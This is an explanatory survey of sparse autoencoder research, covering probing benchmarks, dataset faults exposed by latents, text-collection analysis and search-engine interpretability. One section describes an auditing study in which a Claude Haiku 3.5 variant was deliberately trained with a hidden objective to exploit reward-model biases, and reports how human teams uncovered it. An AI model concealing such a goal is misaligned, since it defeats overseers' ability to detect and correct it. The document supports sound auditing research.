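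Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried this last remedy on three other tasks. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance and removed the lowest-ranked ones. On two of the tasks, the AUC on shifted data rose by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. On one of them, the best latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 on texts translated into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was relevant to the task but too broad, so nobody would have removed the latent.

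### The same comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and whether one sentence follows from another. They used the same layer of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines used the original vectors and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

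The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the baseline methods improves results. For each task, they chose the method with the best score on validation data and reported its score on separate test data. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Someone with both methods would pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test data than with logistic regression alone. If researchers instead report whichever method does best on the test data, adding a method can never lower the score. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead authors say reporting the best test score misled them at first, when SAEs seemed to win on very noisy datasets.

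With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The team had expected SAEs to do better when a dense probe is hard to train, so it also tried these conditions:

- as few as two training examples;
- classes that made up between 5 and 95 percent of the data;
- random flips of up to half the training labels;
- test texts that differed from the training texts, on eight datasets.

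SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of them. Among eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, the newer ones were not significantly better for probing.

An earlier study by Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value across all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method, the share of datasets on which their SAE probes beat a last-token baseline rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines included a probe that learns how to weight the tokens. Anthropic's baseline used the highest value of each raw entry, which is a poor comparison because a raw entry usually has no meaning of its own, as the rotation argument shows.

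The study is not a fully independent confirmation of DeepMind's result, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. A commenter on the lead authors' post argues that even a perfect SAE might do worse than a dense probe, because the model may not represent a task's concept at layer 20, or the concept may consist of many features. A dense probe can still work in these cases by combining weakly related features. The results are therefore good evidence about how well SAEs work as detectors, but much weaker evidence about whether their latents are real features of the model.

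### Faults that readable latents exposed

Both teams found SAEs more useful for finding mistakes in their data. In an early version of DeepMind's experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the prompts and found that only the harmless ones included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. It removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read the prompts. The dense probe also benefited from the cleaning, so its near-perfect score was partly due to the SAEs.

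Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. A latent mainly active on full stops separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it was also most active on punctuation, so a probe without readable latents could have revealed the fault.

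However, the team tried the probe this way only after learning from a latent what to look for. The lead authors say that SAEs made the work considerably easier, since tools for browsing latents already exist. They also think the probe baseline would miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important, because a probe gives one combined score, whereas an SAE lists several latents separately.

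The result on CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, is harder to interpret. One latent was active on many sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. The team took the majority vote of three language models as the truth for 1,000 sentences, and by this standard 25 percent of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was much more accurate than logistic regression.

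A classifier that reproduced CoLA's labels perfectly would score zero on these mislabelled sentences by definition, so the latent's advantage on them does not show that it is more accurate overall. Over all the sentences, the latent, the probes and the original labels were about equally accurate. If each is right on 75 percent of them, and the latent is right on 40 percent of the mislabelled ones, it must be wrong on about 13 percent of the correctly labelled ones. The latent did help people notice that the labels were bad, but it would not classify grammaticality more accurately than those labels.

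### An audit with and without sparse autoencoders

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a blind contest in which four teams of human auditors investigated the Claude Haiku 3.5 variant with a hidden motive, which was later used to test written descriptions of activations. The teams were told that the model might behave in concerning ways, but not how. To succeed, a team had to trace a particular habit to the model's knowledge of reward-model biases and identify over 90 percent of those biases.

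Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. This sample included a pretraining corpus of 4.5 million texts, about one in 10,000 of which was an invented document about the biases. The table gives the time each team took to discover the model's invented knowledge:

| Team | Access | Discovered it? | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data and SAEs | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
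| 2 | Weights, data and SAEs | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." The researcher checked almost 200 latents active on the final full stop before finding one for reward-model biases. The training texts that activate this latent led directly to the invented documents. Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits. It then found a latent that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to add a film recommendation to an answer, and examined latents with similar directions. Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's replies as if the model were already planning what not to mention. The model's continuations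 mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for in the data.

Teams 1 and 2 began as one team. When one member solved the problem in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake, the organizers put that person in a separate team. Because Team 1 was selected for its speed, its time is not a fair sample of what people achieve with SAEs. The other team with SAEs took longer than the team without them, so the table does not show that SAEs made the audit faster.

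Access to the training texts seems to explain why Team 3 succeeded and Team 4 failed. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only talked to the model and searched the texts, while Team 4 could talk to the model but had no texts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also concludes that success relied heavily on access to training samples. If a model developed a motive that no training document stated, auditors could not find the motive by searching for such a document, and the texts that activate a latent might not reveal it either.

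Marks and colleagues later ran Team 1's sentence as a query in a semantic search, using a small embedding model, and an invented document came up as the 20th result. This search doesn't use the audited model, so Team 1's latent may have been active simply because the sentence and the documents are about the same subject.

SAEs did better when the input was an example of the model's behaviour. When the query was a recipe with inappropriate chocolate, the search usually failed, but latents for reward-model biases could still be active. The researchers also tested 100 ordinary questions and found 83 latents that were active more than 90 percent of the time on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Two of these were about reward-model biases. This is better evidence that the SAE revealed something about the model, because the questions had nothing to do with such biases. An auditor could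 read 83 descriptions fairly quickly, but the people who found these two latents already knew the answer.

The researchers then amplified and suppressed latents to test whether they affect the model's habits. The latents for reward-model biases often had large effects, but amplifying one sometimes made the habit less likely, which the researchers could not explain. They conclude that interpretability can in principle help with audits, but that more blind experiments are needed to know whether it does in practice. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a copy of the model that others can use for such experiments.

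### Patterns in large collections of text

DeepMind's team learned about its data, rather than about Gemma, from the question-mark latent in its experiment. Researchers can also use an SAE solely to study data. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run texts from any source through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the highest activation of each of 65,536 latents. This gives every text a long list of possible labels. To compare two collections, they calculate the share of texts in each collection that activate a given latent, then subtract one share from the other. A language model summarizes the largest differences, and another checks each proposed difference against the texts.

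They first compared collections with known differences. The top latents scored 0.75 out of 1 for recovering the genres of film descriptions and 0.8 for recovering the tone of a model's answers. They then compared Grok 4's answers with those of nine other models and found that it pointed out ambiguities 20 percentage points more often. Asking a language model to find the differences directly cost two to eight times as much, and the differences it proposed were smaller on average.

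The method can also find pairs of properties that occur together more often than expected. The team scores each pair by its normalized pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)},$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of texts with property $i$ and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 20 contain emojis, and all the Croatian ones do. The ratio inside the logarithm is 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.02) = 50, and the score is 3.91 / 4.61 = 0.85. A pair that always occurs together scores 1, and an unrelated pair scores 0. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the team keeps only those whose descriptions differ in meaning.

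When the team hid ten texts with artificial correlations among 990 others, the SAE recovered them, whereas a language model found them only when the texts were in certain orders. The team also searched the data used to train Tulu 3, an open model, and found that maths prompts in a particular format were associated with answers containing "I hope it is correct". The trained model had learned to use the phrase when prompted in that format. The team predicted this behaviour from the training data rather than from the model's own activations.

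Social scientists use a related method by Movva and colleagues to generate hypotheses. According to *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), the method encodes each document with an SAE, uses a statistical model to select the latents that best predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline, and has a language model describe those latents. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) stresses that such hypotheses then need formal testing. With 65,536 latents, about 3,300 would pass a test at the 5 percent level even if none were related to the outcome.

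These applications require much less of an SAE than explaining a model does. A latent's description only has to be true of the texts, and researchers can check that by reading them. The latent does not have to be one of Llama's own features, or one that Llama uses.

### Finding unknown concepts and acting on known ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the good and bad results do not conflict. In the tests where SAEs did badly, such as probing, steering and removing knowledge, someone names a concept in advance and the method has to act on it. In the successful applications, researchers use the SAE to find the concept. The concept is "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher could not have said beforehand which one it would be. For example, someone may know what surprise is without knowing that it makes people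 click on headlines.

They give a plausible reason for the difference. A person with labelled examples of a concept can train a probe on the original vectors, which contain all the information in the SAE's code and more. To steer a model towards a named concept, people can ask for it in a prompt, which works far better than amplifying a latent. But neither probing nor prompting gives a list of candidate concepts to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

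The faults in the datasets fit this account well, as does the fact that logistic regression could find them afterwards. Confirming a discovery with a simple method is much easier than making it with one. Jiang and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because their language models had to find the hidden correlations without being given them in advance.

Other results fit this distinction less well. Jiang and colleagues report that SAEs match or outperform dense embeddings at finding texts with a property the user names, a task where the concept is known. Peng and colleagues themselves acknowledge increasingly positive results on such tasks. For unknown concepts, SAEs can help only if they have a latent for the right one. The SAEs in the later audits by AI agents had none for Haiku's hidden motive.

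Detection and discovery tasks also treat errors differently. A detector is tested on each prompt, and every miss counts against it. Someone looking for hypotheses can discard ten bad ones and keep the eleventh, and nobody counts the patterns the SAE failed to list. So part of the apparent advantage in discovery may come from more forgiving tests. This matters little to a social scientist who wants a new idea, but an auditor also needs to know which patterns are missing from the list.

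### Predicting a search engine's rankings

The best evidence that latents help people predict a model comes from a study of a search engine. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained SAEs on the query and passage embeddings of SimLM, a retriever that ranks passages by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. Replacing the original embeddings with the SAEs' reconstructions lowered the retriever's mean reciprocal rank from 0.411 to 0.328 with 32 active latents and to 0.371 with 128. Using 128 latents thus preserved more of the ranking quality, but the latents were harder to interpret. When given ten passages, a language model picked out the one unrelated passage 86 percent of the time with 32 active latents, 76 percent with 128, and 46 percent with the individual entries of the original embeddings.

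Six graduate students then worked with the more readable code. Given the descriptions and strengths of a passage's active latents, they picked the right passage out of ten 94 percent of the time. In another test, they saw a query and two passages, with the active latents of all three, and predicted which passage the retriever would rank higher. They were right on 90 to 94 percent of the pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

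Park and colleagues conclude that the descriptions help people predict the model, but they report no results for people who saw only the query and the passages. A good retriever usually ranks the more relevant passage higher, so people might predict well without any latents. This objection is partly answered by the pairs in which the retriever had ranked an irrelevant passage among its top 1,000 and the relevant one lower. If the relevance labels are correct, someone judging by relevance alone would be wrong on all of these pairs, but the students were right on 92 percent of them.

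The latents probably helped here, and the task suits them. The retriever's score, like the output of a classifier's last layer, is close to a sum over what the two embeddings share. The students could compare activation values without needing to know how the retriever computed the embeddings.

Explaining an individual ranking is harder. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", the retriever ranked a passage about immune responses above the correct passage about viruses. Park and colleagues attribute this to a latent for the immune system that the query shares with the wrong passage. But the query also shares a latent about "living" with the correct passage, and they do not list that latent for the wrong one. Multiplying each shared latent's listed values for the query and passage gives 3.36 × 2.93 = 9.8 for the immune system and 3.29 × 4.72 = 15.5 for "living". These values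 give extra weight to rare latents, so the products are not the retriever's scores. Still, the shared immune latent alone does not explain the ranking. Removing it from the query and ranking the passages again would test its role.

The same team built a search engine that matches texts directly by their shared latents. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.368, below SimLM's 0.411 but above the 0.340 of SPLADE, an established method that matches weighted words. Its index took up 1.27 gigabytes, compared with 26 gigabytes for SimLM. The smaller index is a practical benefit of sparsity that does not require anyone to read the latents.

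### Predicting a language model's behaviour

No controlled study appears to have tested whether people predict a *language model's* outputs better after reading its named latents or descriptions of its activations. Researchers did predict two errors from a bracket-closing circuit, but they had studied a very small model in detail, and nobody compared them with people who had only seen the model make mistakes.

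*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) is the closest study, though it tests explanations that models write about themselves. It has people, and language models standing in for people, predict a model's answers in two phases to see whether the explanations improve their predictions. Researchers could use the same design to test readings of activations. If people are right 80 percent of the time without a reading and 82 percent with one, the reading has added two points, which the 82 percent figure alone would not show. Some participants should also get plausible but incorrect readings, since any extra text might improve predictions by making people think harder.

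Such studies need many participants, so researchers often use language models in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanations. A language model may predict another model's answer because it would give the same answer itself, and its success would then not show whether the explanation is useful to a person.
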